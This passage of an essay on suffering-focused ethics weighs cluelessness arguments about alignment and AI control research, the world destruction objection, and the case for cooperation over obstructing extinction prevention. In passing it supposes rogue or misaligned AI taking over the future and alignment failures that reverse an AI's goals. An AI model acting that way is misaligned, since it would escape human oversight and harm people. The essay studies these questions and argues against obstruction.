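DiGiovanni has since turned this kind of doubt into a general argument about altruism. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sets out three premises:

- To prefer one action to another for its total consequences, a person needs grounds to expect that they would give it a higher expected value if they could take every possible consequence into account.
- If their understanding of the consequences is too coarse, they have no grounds to expect a higher value, a lower one or an equal one.
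- Everyone's understanding of the total consequences of any action is that coarse, partly because there are important possibilities that nobody has thought of.

If all three are true, nobody can justify preferring any action because of its total consequences, whether that action is doing alignment work or opposing it. People can still act for other reasons, such as honesty or compassion.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, worked through an example about AI control, which is research on preventing AI systems from doing damage even if they are misaligned. He considered four kinds of future: one where rogue AI permanently shapes a spacefaring civilisation, one where benevolent humans do, one where malevolent humans do, and one where something else happens. He guessed a range for the value of each and for how control research would change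 its probability. The values are those that a typical effective altruist concerned with the long term might assign, though he says the conclusion doesn't depend on this.

In one calculation, control research makes rogue AI two percentage points less likely and rule by benevolent humans one point more likely, with the remaining point divided between the other two futures. A future under rogue AI is worth 0.7. The research has a net value of +0.0058 if a future under benevolent humans is worth 2, and −0.0122 if that future is worth only 0.2. Both values are within his range. The table adds his other two comparisons, which use different starting values.

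| What differs between the two estimates | Net value if it goes well | Net value if it goes badly |
|---|---|---|
| A future under benevolent humans is worth 2 or 0.2 | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |
| The research makes rogue AI half a point less likely or half a point more likely | +0.0005 | −0.0045 |
| The research makes rule by benevolent humans 0.2 points more likely or only 0.04 points, with the rest going to "something else" | +0.0010 | −0.0003 |

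In the second comparison, control research could make rogue AI more likely if it made companies complacent or led them to develop AI faster. In the third, control research prevents some AI takeovers but makes other outcomes more likely, possibly including a war fought with new weapons.

DiGiovanni says he made up the numbers. With ranges this wide, the change of sign is unsurprising, so the example is only as strong as his reasons for not narrowing them. One reason is that broad categories such as "benevolent humans" cover very different futures. Another is that the considerations people have noticed may be a biased sample. Someone who wants to act may think of reasons for acting more readily, and what people read and whom they talk to also affect what they notice. He also doesn't accept that the unknown effects cancel out, because discovering one new danger or benefit should change what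 we expect of those still undiscovered.

Many people feel sure that alignment work is good overall, whatever such models show. In *How to not do decision theory backwards*, DiGiovanni argues that a bare intuition about what to do is not itself a reason to do it. The intuition might reflect good reasons that a person can't put into words, but it is weak evidence where people get little feedback on whether their intuitions are right. Byrnes's firefighter gets this feedback, because the effect of water on a fire is soon clear. Nobody has seen how a civilisation spread across galaxies turns out, so nobody has had feedback on their intuitions about it.

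The philosopher Richard Chappell thinks this leads to a conclusion that is harder to believe than its premises. In *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026), he says we can reasonably expect a nuclear war to be bad overall, even if we can't prove it to a sceptic. He proposes that actions with good visible effects are more likely than not to have good long-run effects. A commenter asked why anyone should trust him over an "Anti-Richard" who knows the same arguments and guesses the opposite. Chappell answered that every philosophical position rests on judgements that others can dispute. His principle is a sensible default for value as a whole, but it gives little help with suffering alone. Saving everyone from a rogue AI would be an enormous visible good, but the dispute is about whether the survivors or their AI would later create more suffering.

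### Judging by degrees

Magnus Vinding accepts that people should consider a range of estimates but rejects DiGiovanni's rule for comparing actions, which ranks one above another only if it does better on every plausible estimate. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (Vinding, 2026) gives an example in which a group of beings will be tortured for life unless someone acts. Estimates of the effect of acting range from preventing all of the torture to adding a nanosecond of it. Under DiGiovanni's rule, that one unfavourable estimate makes the choice indeterminate. Vinding finds this implausible and concludes that one action can be better justified than another to a greater or lesser degree.

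As a simple example of such a measure, he takes the midpoint of each action's range of expected values, finds the difference between the midpoints, and divides it by the sum of half the width of each range. Doing nothing has a value of zero here, so for a single action compared with doing nothing this becomes

(best + worst) / (best − worst)

In the torture example, the result is almost exactly 1, a very strong case for acting.

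Applying the measure to the model of alignment work gives a less clear result. If a is still 1, u is still 10, and f could be anywhere from 0% to 60%, then with n at 20 the work prevents 9 units of suffering at best and adds 2.4 at worst, for a score of +0.58. With n at 1,000, it still prevents 9 at best but adds about 590 at worst, for a score of −0.97. The score is also −0.97 if n could be anywhere between 20 and 1,000, because only the two ends of the range count. The measure therefore gives a verdict where DiGiovanni's rule gives none, but the verdict depends almost entirely on the most speculative estimate. Vinding doesn't insist on this measure, and a different one might give less weight to the extremes.

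DiGiovanni has some sympathy with the criticism of his rule but thinks the problem recurs. If people can't say even roughly where the ends of the range are, they can't tell which way the balance leans. Vinding replies that far fewer cases would still be undecidable than under DiGiovanni's rule.

Vinding's essay shared second place in a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. The winner, Elliott Thornley, argued that someone who accepts a wide range of estimates can still choose an action that is best on at least one of them and rule out the rest (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). A judge objected that this is very weak support for an action, because continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one estimate and terrible on another that favours leaving and campaigning for a pause. Aldred and Tremlett report that the competition drew 76 essays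 and that none significantly changed the judges' minds. DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, so this was not an independent test of his argument.

Vinding has the stronger argument about unanimity, since a single slightly unfavourable estimate shouldn't cancel an overwhelming case for acting. But alignment work differs from his torture example because the unfavourable estimates are more than slight and come from a mechanism that many of the people involved take seriously. A rule that allows degrees of justification can support a verdict on alignment work only if someone first narrows down how common and how bad the worst near misses would be.

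### Different kinds of alignment work

It may be easier to judge particular kinds of work than the whole field. Byrnes suggested that he and St. Jules were discussing different kinds. St. Jules seemed to have in mind what Byrnes called "ambitious value alignment", which aims to match an AI's goals as closely as possible to the full complexity of human values. Byrnes meant any research that reduces the risk of catastrophic accidents with advanced AI, including research that might conclude that ambitious value alignment is too dangerous.

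Ambitious value alignment has both the largest potential benefit and the largest risk. If it succeeded, the AI might prevent suffering that its operators would never have thought about. But it also requires an AI that represents what people fear, which exposes it to sign flips and threats. In the discussion, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo agreed with St. Jules that this makes some research on how AI can learn human values risky, such as inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers what people want from their behavior. He added that many other factors matter. Byrnes thought that current research of this kind was more about understanding the problem than about building methods for advanced AI. He also wrote that he wasn't sure anyone was really working on ambitious alignment, then added that this was an overstatement.

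An AI built for limited tasks would not need a complete description of human values, so a smaller share of its failures should be of the very worst kind. If this lowered n from 1,000 to 20 in the model, the limit on f would rise from 0.9% to 47%. But such an AI would leave the larger decisions to its operators, who might be careless or cruel. They might also use the time it gained them to build a more ambitious AI, which would only delay the danger.

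St. Jules doubted that the two kinds of research can be kept apart. Work on learning values may contribute to a risky attempt at ambitious alignment years later, even if the researchers who did that work advise against the attempt. He also thought researchers were unlikely to agree on whether to make such an attempt when it mattered most, because they differ in their ethics and in how likely they consider the worst outcomes. Byrnes replied that without the research, nobody would have good safety ideas to agree on.

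The case that alignment work lowers expected suffering is clearest for accident prevention, especially if it concentrates on the worst accidents. This work includes testing AI systems before release and studying how a small error could reverse a system's goal. Suppose that near misses have a 5% chance and would cause 1,000 units of suffering. Halving their severity would lower expected suffering by 25 units. If unaligned AI had a 50% chance, turning all of that chance into success would lower expected suffering by only 4.5 units. These numbers are invented too, but they illustrate why Gloor's verdict depends so much on whether researchers attend to the worst failures. The benefit would be smaller if better protection encouraged developers to take on more dangerous projects.

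Gloor considers AI policy and strategy particularly valuable on downside-focused views, because careful and cooperative development would avoid the rushed methods that an arms race encourages. Byrnes is more doubtful about governance and wouldn't be surprised if plausible drawbacks were far more common among governance projects than technical ones. Luke Muehlhauser of the funder Open Philanthropy, quoted by St. Jules, found that nearly every AI project he investigated was almost as likely to do harm as good, and he ended up mostly supporting efforts to increase knowledge and train people. He was judging effects on the long-term future in general, not on suffering alone, but the same problem arises for suffering. For example, slowing every leading developer would give them all more time to find dangerous mistakes, but an agreement that slowed only the careful ones could leave the most powerful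 AI in the hands of careless developers.

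## If survival might increase suffering, why not oppose work against extinction?

If suffering were all that mattered, no world could be better than an empty one, so it would seem that people should welcome the end of the world or even bring it about. Critics have used this point against suffering-focused views for about 70 years. They argue that any theory that recommends killing all of humanity must be false, because nearly everyone is sure that doing so would be monstrously wrong.

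Some writers doubt that humanity's survival reduces suffering. If they expect a surviving humanity to cause more suffering than it prevents, they have to explain why they don't obstruct people trying to prevent extinction. Most of these writers reject obstruction, but some of their reasons are stronger than others.

### The world destruction argument

In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) traces the objection to the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius, who raised it in 1955 against his own view that no amount of good can make up for certain evils. R. N. Smart published an English version in 1958, aimed at negative utilitarianism, and several philosophers, including Toby Ord, have repeated it since. The objection is strongest against the absolute form of the theory, which holds that only suffering counts. In one version, the world has become a paradise where people will still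 occasionally feel a mild, brief pain. The theory implies that it would be right to kill everyone instantly and painlessly to prevent that pain.

Knutsson replies that classical utilitarianism has a parallel problem. It implies that killing everyone would be right if enough happier beings took their place. Dale Jamieson described this "replacement argument" in 1984, but philosophers have barely mentioned it since. The theory implies the same even in a paradise where nobody suffers, if the replacements would have slightly more happiness in total.

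The table shows how the two theories differ. The numbers are invented, and all the deaths are painless.

| Future | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| The present population lives on | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Nobody lives | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Happier beings replace everyone | 130 | 45 | 85 |

A negative utilitarian would choose the empty world, and a classical utilitarian would choose the replacement. If the empty world were not an option, the negative utilitarian would keep the present population, because replacing it adds 25 units of suffering. The classical utilitarian would still replace it for a net gain of 5. Knutsson therefore rejects the defence that classical utilitarianism recommends killing in fewer situations. Each theory recommends killing in some cases where the other doesn't, and nobody has said how to count possible cases.

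Knutsson also finds killing to prevent suffering less objectionable than killing to create happiness. He compares it to euthanising an injured animal, or to a police officer shooting someone who is about to kill. These comparisons are weak because euthanasia is done for the animal's benefit and the attacker is responsible for the danger, whereas most of the people who would die if the world were destroyed are innocent and want to go on living. Knutsson doesn't believe their deaths would deprive them of any happiness, because he thinks no experience is better than neutral, but most people would describe their own experience differently.

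Some utilitarians answer such cases by separating what makes an act right from how people should make decisions. On this "indirect" approach, people do the most good by following firm rules, such as a rule against killing, instead of calculating the consequences every time. Knutsson thinks this defense fails for both theories, because an exceptional killing could still count as right, and a utilitarian would especially want to calculate when the stakes are enormous.

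He shows only that the argument is a poor reason to choose classical over negative utilitarianism. A person who believes in a strong duty not to kill innocent people can reject both verdicts, however much weight they give to suffering. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson concedes that objections to negative utilitarianism have little force in comparing the two theories if classical utilitarianism faces similar ones. His 2022 draft offers new objections that he believes only negative utilitarianism faces, according to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, which claims to find counterparts for these too. *Exit Duty Generator* (Häyry, 2023) instead revises negative utilitarianism so that it no longer requires anyone to end all sentient life. The revised theory is based on needs, including the need not to suffer.

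### Reasons against obstruction

In the philosophers' cases, one person can act alone and be certain of the result, whereas actually opposing work against extinction would mean obstructing other people, with very uncertain effects. DiGiovanni doubts that preventing extinction is good in expectation, but he argues strongly against trying to make extinction more likely, especially by violence.

One of his reasons is that it would severely damage the cause of reducing suffering. Tomasik has the same fear, and notes that eugenics is more taboo today than it would have been without the Nazis' atrocities. Secrecy would not remove the danger. Tomasik's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014) warns that one slip could ruin a reputation and that deception may show in ways the deceiver doesn't notice. Fewer than 50 people work explicitly on s-risks, so the conduct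 of any one of them would reflect on all the others.

DiGiovanni also warns that deliberately raising the risk of extinction may raise the risk of catastrophes that people survive. If Gloor is right that civilisation would probably recover from most of these, someone who tried to prevent future suffering by causing extinction would likely cause terrible suffering now and leave survivors to rebuild, perhaps with worse values. This is also a reason not to block work to prevent pandemics or nuclear war.

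Moral uncertainty is another reason not to oppose work against extinction. People who give priority to suffering might have held other values if they had had different genes or circumstances, and new arguments could still change their minds. If they are wrong about ethics, extinction would be an irreversible loss. It is hard to say how much weight this deserves, because there is no agreed way to compare stakes across moral theories.

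DiGiovanni's appeal to common sense is easier to put into numbers. Suppose a shocking conclusion of this kind is correct in one case out of 100, and a careful person judges 90% of such cases correctly. Out of 1,000 cases, they would rightly accept the conclusion in 9 and wrongly accept it in 99, so they would be wrong about 92% of the time when they accepted it. The danger grows with the number of people who might act on their own judgement. If 50 people each had an independent 2% chance of making the mistake, the chance that at least one of them would make it is about 64%.

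The remaining item on DiGiovanni's list is cooperation with people who hold other values, which could benefit both sides. Gloor adds a reason that doesn't depend on anyone benefiting. He thinks morality may consist of care for others and respect for their life goals. Someone whose care for others gives priority to suffering could still have a duty not to wreck what other people are living for. Most people want humanity to go on, both for its own sake and for their families and communities.

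Gloor also points out that differences in values are only part of the problem. He imagines two altruists who both think creating happiness is a tenth as important as reducing suffering. One is optimistic about the future, and the other has become pessimistic after reading some new arguments. They still disagree after talking it over. Gloor says no good could come of each feeling entitled to sabotage the other's work.

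### If the estimate became confident

Nobody knows whether survival raises expected suffering, which is a reason not to act as if it does. But suppose much better evidence showed that it does.

Let P be the chance that humanity settles space, and R the suffering this would cause. Opposition that lowered P by an amount d would prevent d × R. Cooperation that won safeguards able to remove a share k of the suffering would prevent P × k × R. Opposition therefore prevents more suffering only if

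d > P × k

R doesn't affect the comparison, because a worse future makes opposition and safeguards more valuable in the same proportion. If P is 70%, safeguards that remove 1% of the suffering are worth as much as lowering P by 0.7 percentage points. Tomasik thinks resistance is very unlikely to succeed, since other people would keep developing the technology and would eventually hold most of the world's power. Opposition would also make safeguards harder to win, because the technology's developers would be less willing to listen. The comparison favours cooperation as long as safeguards are realistic, though nobody has a good estimate of k either.

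Good evidence would also strengthen the case for open argument. Evidence strong enough to make a small group confident should persuade many other people, and humanity could then choose to survive without settling space. Tomasik thinks society should discuss whether it wants colonisation. Arguing against colonisation is very different from obstructing efforts to keep people alive.

The other reasons would still hold to different degrees. Moral uncertainty would remain, because it concerns how much suffering matters, not how much there will be. The danger of leaving survivors in a worse world depends on the chance of recovery, which the new evidence might not change. The argument from common sense would weaken if many people had independently checked the reasoning, but it would still apply to someone who was alone in their confidence. Gloor's duty of respect would hold as long as people wanted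 humanity to continue.

An absolute negative utilitarian can't appeal to that duty. Their reasons not to oppose work against extinction all depend on the consequences of opposing it, and wouldn't apply to someone who could act alone and was sure to succeed. The world destruction argument therefore remains a serious objection to the absolute view, even though people who hold that view have good practical reasons to cooperate. Writers who also recognise duties to others can give the answer most people want, that killing everyone would be wrong even if it worked.

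### Gains from trade

Groups that want different futures can trade with each other so that both benefit, which economists call gains from trade. Suppose one group spends 10 units of money on raising the chance that humanity survives, and another spends 10 on lowering it, for instance by campaigning against research funding. If each changes the chance by one percentage point, their efforts cancel out and they have wasted 20 units between them.

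Both groups would hate some futures, such as one where a permanent dictatorship tortures its subjects. Suppose each group could make that future half a percentage point less likely by spending its 10 units on preventing it. If both groups switched their spending to this, that future would become a full percentage point less likely, and the chance of survival would stay the same.

However, each group would prefer that only the other switch. Suppose a one-point change in the chance of survival is worth 4 to the group that wants that change and −4 to the other, while each half-point reduction in the chance of the dictatorship is worth 3 to both. The table lists the survival group's result first.

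| | Suffering group opposes survival work | Suffering group works on the shared aim |
|---|---|---|
| **Survival group promotes survival** | 0, 0 | 7, −1 |
| **Survival group works on the shared aim** | −1, 7 | 6, 6 |

Each group does better by going back to its own cause, whatever the other does, so both can end up with 0 when they could have had 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation is easier if the groups meet repeatedly. Suppose a group that cheats gets 7 once and nothing afterwards, because the other never cooperates with it again. If the chance of another round is w, continued cooperation is worth 6/(1 − w) on average, which is more than 7 if w is greater than 1/7.

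Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, is encouraged by the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments between strategies for repeated games of this kind. The successful strategies were never the first to cheat, but they responded when the other player cheated. Tomasik concludes that people who want to reduce suffering should cooperate first and temporarily stop if the other side doesn't reciprocate. The race to build the first AI with general abilities could be a final round, after which the winner wouldn't need to cooperate, though he points out that many smaller decisions come before it.

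Ord proposed a similar trade in 2008. Charities for and against gun control could agree to give some of the funds that would otherwise cancel out to a cause that both support. Tomasik had never heard of an organisation that arranged this, and suggests several explanations. The two sides may fail to agree on a rate of exchange because each thinks its own money achieves more. Some donors may give to show which side they are on rather than to change policy. Campaigning groups also do other things that their opponents' work doesn't cancel. The same is true of work against extinction, which protects people who are alive now.

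The example also doesn't apply to suffering-focused groups that already refrain from opposition, because they have no spending to cancel. They could threaten to start spending on opposition and demand payment not to, but that would be extortion and would destroy the trust that any later deal would need.

### Trade without a fight

Two groups can gain from a compromise even if neither has spent anything on opposing the other. Tomasik imagines deep ecologists and animal welfarists racing to build an AI that will let the winner decide what happens to nature. The deep ecologists want to preserve nature as it is, while the animal welfarists want to end the suffering of wild animals, even if that means eliminating most habitats. Each group has a 50% chance of winning, and values winning at 100 and losing at 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

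The ecologists care more about variety and large, majestic animals than about the number of termites. The welfarists could therefore remove 60% of the suffering animals, choosing those the ecologists would miss least, and keep some of every species. If each side values this compromise at 60, both do better than they would by racing. The compromise is also certain, which helps anyone who would be satisfied with part of what they want.

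Cooperation can work even if neither side cares about the other's values. In another of Tomasik's examples, two clubs promote rival text editors, and each thinks the other does harm. If both help to organise a fair, each gets a result worth 10, but if both work only on their own stalls, each gets 7.5. The larger audience makes up for the harm that each club believes the other's new members will do.

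Some agents would still refuse to compromise. If someone thought that the value of a happy brain grew with the square of its size, a 50% chance of using all the matter in reach would be worth twice as much to them as a guarantee of half. Tomasik expects such agents to be rare. A more familiar problem is that people hold some values sacred and become less willing to compromise on them when offered money. The survival of humanity may be one of these values for many people. People seem more willing to trade one sacred value for another, so a promise to protect life might work better than a payment.

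A more speculative reason to cooperate is what Oesterheld, following the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, calls superrationality. If two people reason in the same way, one person's decision to cooperate is evidence that the other will too. Oesterheld doubts that humans are usually similar enough for this to matter much between them. But a very large universe may contain many agents who think about such decisions exactly as we do but have different values. If we are considerate, that is evidence that they are too, so anyone who cares about what happens where they live has a reason to be considerate. This argument depends on controversial ideas about decisions and on the size of the universe, so it adds little to the ordinary case for cooperation.

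### What each side would owe

Tomasik favours a compromise in which people who want to reduce suffering would accept space colonisation if its supporters worked harder to prevent the suffering it might cause. The supporters would focus more on making colonisation humane and well governed, and less on making it likely.

It's unclear whether this commits the first group to supporting work against extinction or only to not interfering with it. Tomasik's general rule is to help people with other values when they gain a lot and the helpers give up little, as long as they cooperate in return. Restraint usually meets this test, because people give up little by leaving someone else's vaccine research alone. Active support may not, because money spent on preventing extinction could have gone to reducing suffering. But some support takes almost no money or effort, such as sharing relevant research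 or speaking well of a project in public.

Gloor asks downside-focused altruists for restraint and thinks reducing extinction risk can be part of a fair compromise. In return, he wants people who work against extinction to offset some of the expected harm with targeted work against s-risks, especially those involving AI. DiGiovanni thinks the two sides could do better by cooperating on projects that are more promising, on many views, than raising or lowering extinction risk. He adds that work against extinction may be less cooperative than it looks, because some of the people it affects might reject it after reflecting on their values.

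The share of money needed for a full offset depends on how effective targeted work is. In the earlier invented example with four futures, cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point added 12.6 units of expected suffering, while shifting one percentage point of probability from a bad settlement of space to a good one removed 99.9. If a unit of money changed both probabilities equally, about 11% of the combined budget would have to go to targeted work. If targeted work were ten times less effective per unit of money, the share would be about 56%. Nobody yet knows whether the compromise would be cheap or very expensive for people who want to prevent extinction.

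An offset also works best when it preserves what the other side values. Suppose a future is wonderful for most people, but a group suffers because of one specific problem. Almost everyone would want to solve that problem, but only people with very strong suffering-focused views would accept losing the whole future to end it. Gloor therefore favours precise remedies, such as research on the worst AI failures.

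### A limit on preventing extinction

Knutsson has since proposed a stricter condition. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, draws on the ethics of risk, which examines when it is acceptable to expose others to danger. He considers it especially hard to justify when several things are true:

- The possible harm is severe.
- The people in danger have not consented.
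- Someone else would get the benefit, particularly whoever makes the decision.
- The benefit is "pure", meaning that it doesn't reduce anything bad.

For example, a driver may take a patient to hospital a little faster than usual to spare them chronic pain, even though this slightly increases the danger to pedestrians. It would be wrong to put pedestrians in the same danger just to intensify someone's pleasure.

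Knutsson thinks that settling space to create happy lives meets all four conditions. Future people can't consent, and their suffering could be worse than any possible today. The people who suffered in a bad future would not be the same people who would have been happy in a good one, and nobody would be accepting a risk for a chance at their own happiness. He compares settling space for the glory of civilisation, rather than for anyone's happiness, to causing misery and death among innocent people for the glory of a nation.

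He judges extinction by the same standards. In his view, everyone's death would be billions of personal disasters and should count as much as any other involuntary mass death on that scale. He gives no additional weight to the end of the species or to the happy people who would never exist. He concludes that people who want to prevent extinction should generally limit themselves to measures that reduce, or at least don't increase, the risk of severe suffering on a large scale. Preventing great wars would qualify, and so would some AI safety mechanisms. He particularly recommends helping the victims of wars of aggression in ways that also strengthen their defences, because this relieves suffering now and may discourage future wars.

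The limit is hard to apply here because preventing extinction saves people who are already alive, so it isn't a pure benefit. By the reasoning of the hospital example, that should justify exposing future people to some risk, but Knutsson gives no way to decide how much. He replies that a group acts selfishly if it secures its own survival in a way that harms later generations. But a doctor who saves anyone who will have children also exposes later people to harm, and few would call the doctor selfish.

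Whether a measure against extinction passes also depends largely on who has the burden of proof. Almost none could pass if supporters had to show that it didn't raise the risk of vast suffering, but almost all would if critics had to show that it did. The limit is a clear guide only when a measure's effect on suffering is fairly clear, which it isn't for most work on pandemics or asteroids.

Knutsson's principles also count heavily against opposing work to prevent extinction. Anyone who deliberately made extinction more likely would expose billions of people to death without their consent, mainly for the sake of others who don't yet exist. The benefit would not be pure, since the aim would be to prevent suffering, but the other three conditions would still hold. His paper is therefore a reason for the majority to choose its projects more carefully, but it doesn't justify sabotaging them.

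### Will the majority keep its side?

Tomasik hopes that supporters of colonisation will respond to restraint with safeguards, but he doesn't describe any agreement in which they have promised to do so. He recognises that cooperation can fail, and gives the example of US president Barack Obama, who repeatedly made concessions to his Republican opponents and got nothing in return.

It may also be hard to tell whether the majority has responded. AI companies have their own reasons to make their systems safe, so they might have adopted a new safety measure anyway. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that the effects of a policy change are often spread out and costly to measure, especially in large organisations. Suffering-focused groups could ask for specific commitments whose absence would be easy to notice, such as funding for s-risk research that companies would otherwise neglect.

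Timing also favours the majority. The minority has to show restraint now, while many of the safeguards would matter only after people had begun to settle space, when the majority would already have what it wanted. Tomasik thinks a lasting deal would be easiest to make before the first probes leave, but he doubts that anyone could guarantee that minds far from Earth would keep the same goals for billions of years. Even if every region sent representatives to a congress at the centre of our supercluster of galaxies, the most distant would need 110 million years for the round trip. A promise would have to be built into whatever leaves Earth, so keeping it is partly a technical problem.

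Suffering-focused groups also have only weak ways to penalise the majority for breaking a promise. If they responded by opposing human survival, they would damage their reputation and break the duties that Gloor describes. They can refuse support or criticise the majority in public, but the majority may not need their support or be much affected by their criticism.

### What a small group can offer

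Tomasik accepts that what a group gets from a bargain depends on its power. A group should expect roughly what it could achieve by continuing to compete, which isn't much for a small group. But a small group can still gain a lot if others can provide what it wants without giving up much.

Suppose a small group has a 2% chance of persuading society to give up colonisation, and colonisation's supporters have a 98% chance of getting everything they want if neither side compromises. Suppose also that safeguards would give the supporters 99% of what they want and the small group 30%. Both sides would gain from agreeing to the safeguards, since without a deal the supporters can expect 98% on average and the group 2%. If the group's chance of success were only 0.1%, the supporters would refuse, because they could expect 99.9% without a deal. A purely self-interested majority will accept safeguards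 only if the share it gives up is smaller than the small group's chance of success.

This favours precise requests that are easy to grant. A ban on one especially painful training method is more likely to succeed than a demand to build far fewer minds. The group might also become more powerful later. Tomasik expects concern for wild animals to grow and would not want its supporters to settle for too little too early. He compares them to start-up founders deciding whether to sell. But waiting is risky. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012.

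A small group can also offer knowledge. People who have spent years thinking about how AI could cause vast suffering may notice dangers that others would also want to avoid. This may be their most valuable contribution, because the majority benefits from it without having to fear the group.

### Who speaks for those who would suffer?

The beings with the most at stake can't bargain for themselves, because animals can't negotiate and the digital minds that might suffer don't exist yet. They depend entirely on how many people care about them and how much influence those people have. If their advocates have 2% of the power, a bargain based on power gives these beings' interests about 2% of the weight, even if the beings make up nearly everyone who will ever live.

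In another of Tomasik's examples, a company trains its robots with a very effective method that makes them suffer. Campaigners want to ban it, and after a long fight the two sides agree that the company may use the method only when it can show an ethics committee a clear need. Far fewer robots now suffer, and both sides may be satisfied. But the robots that still suffer had no say in the agreement, and some might have wanted their advocates to hold out for a ban.

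Tomasik also compares suffering computer programs to pollution. People who object to them could offer others some of the resources they would otherwise control in exchange for using alternatives that don't suffer. Compensating those who cause the harm may be the best that the victims' advocates can do when they are weak, but it would be unjust by most people's standards, and it could encourage others to create suffering in order to be compensated for stopping.

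These are reasons to want better terms, and perhaps rights for digital minds and animals that no majority could bargain away. They don't support opposing human survival, since a failed attempt to prevent it would leave the victims with fewer allies and less protection. They also mean that an agreement between two groups of present-day humans isn't enough to make a future acceptable to everyone in it.
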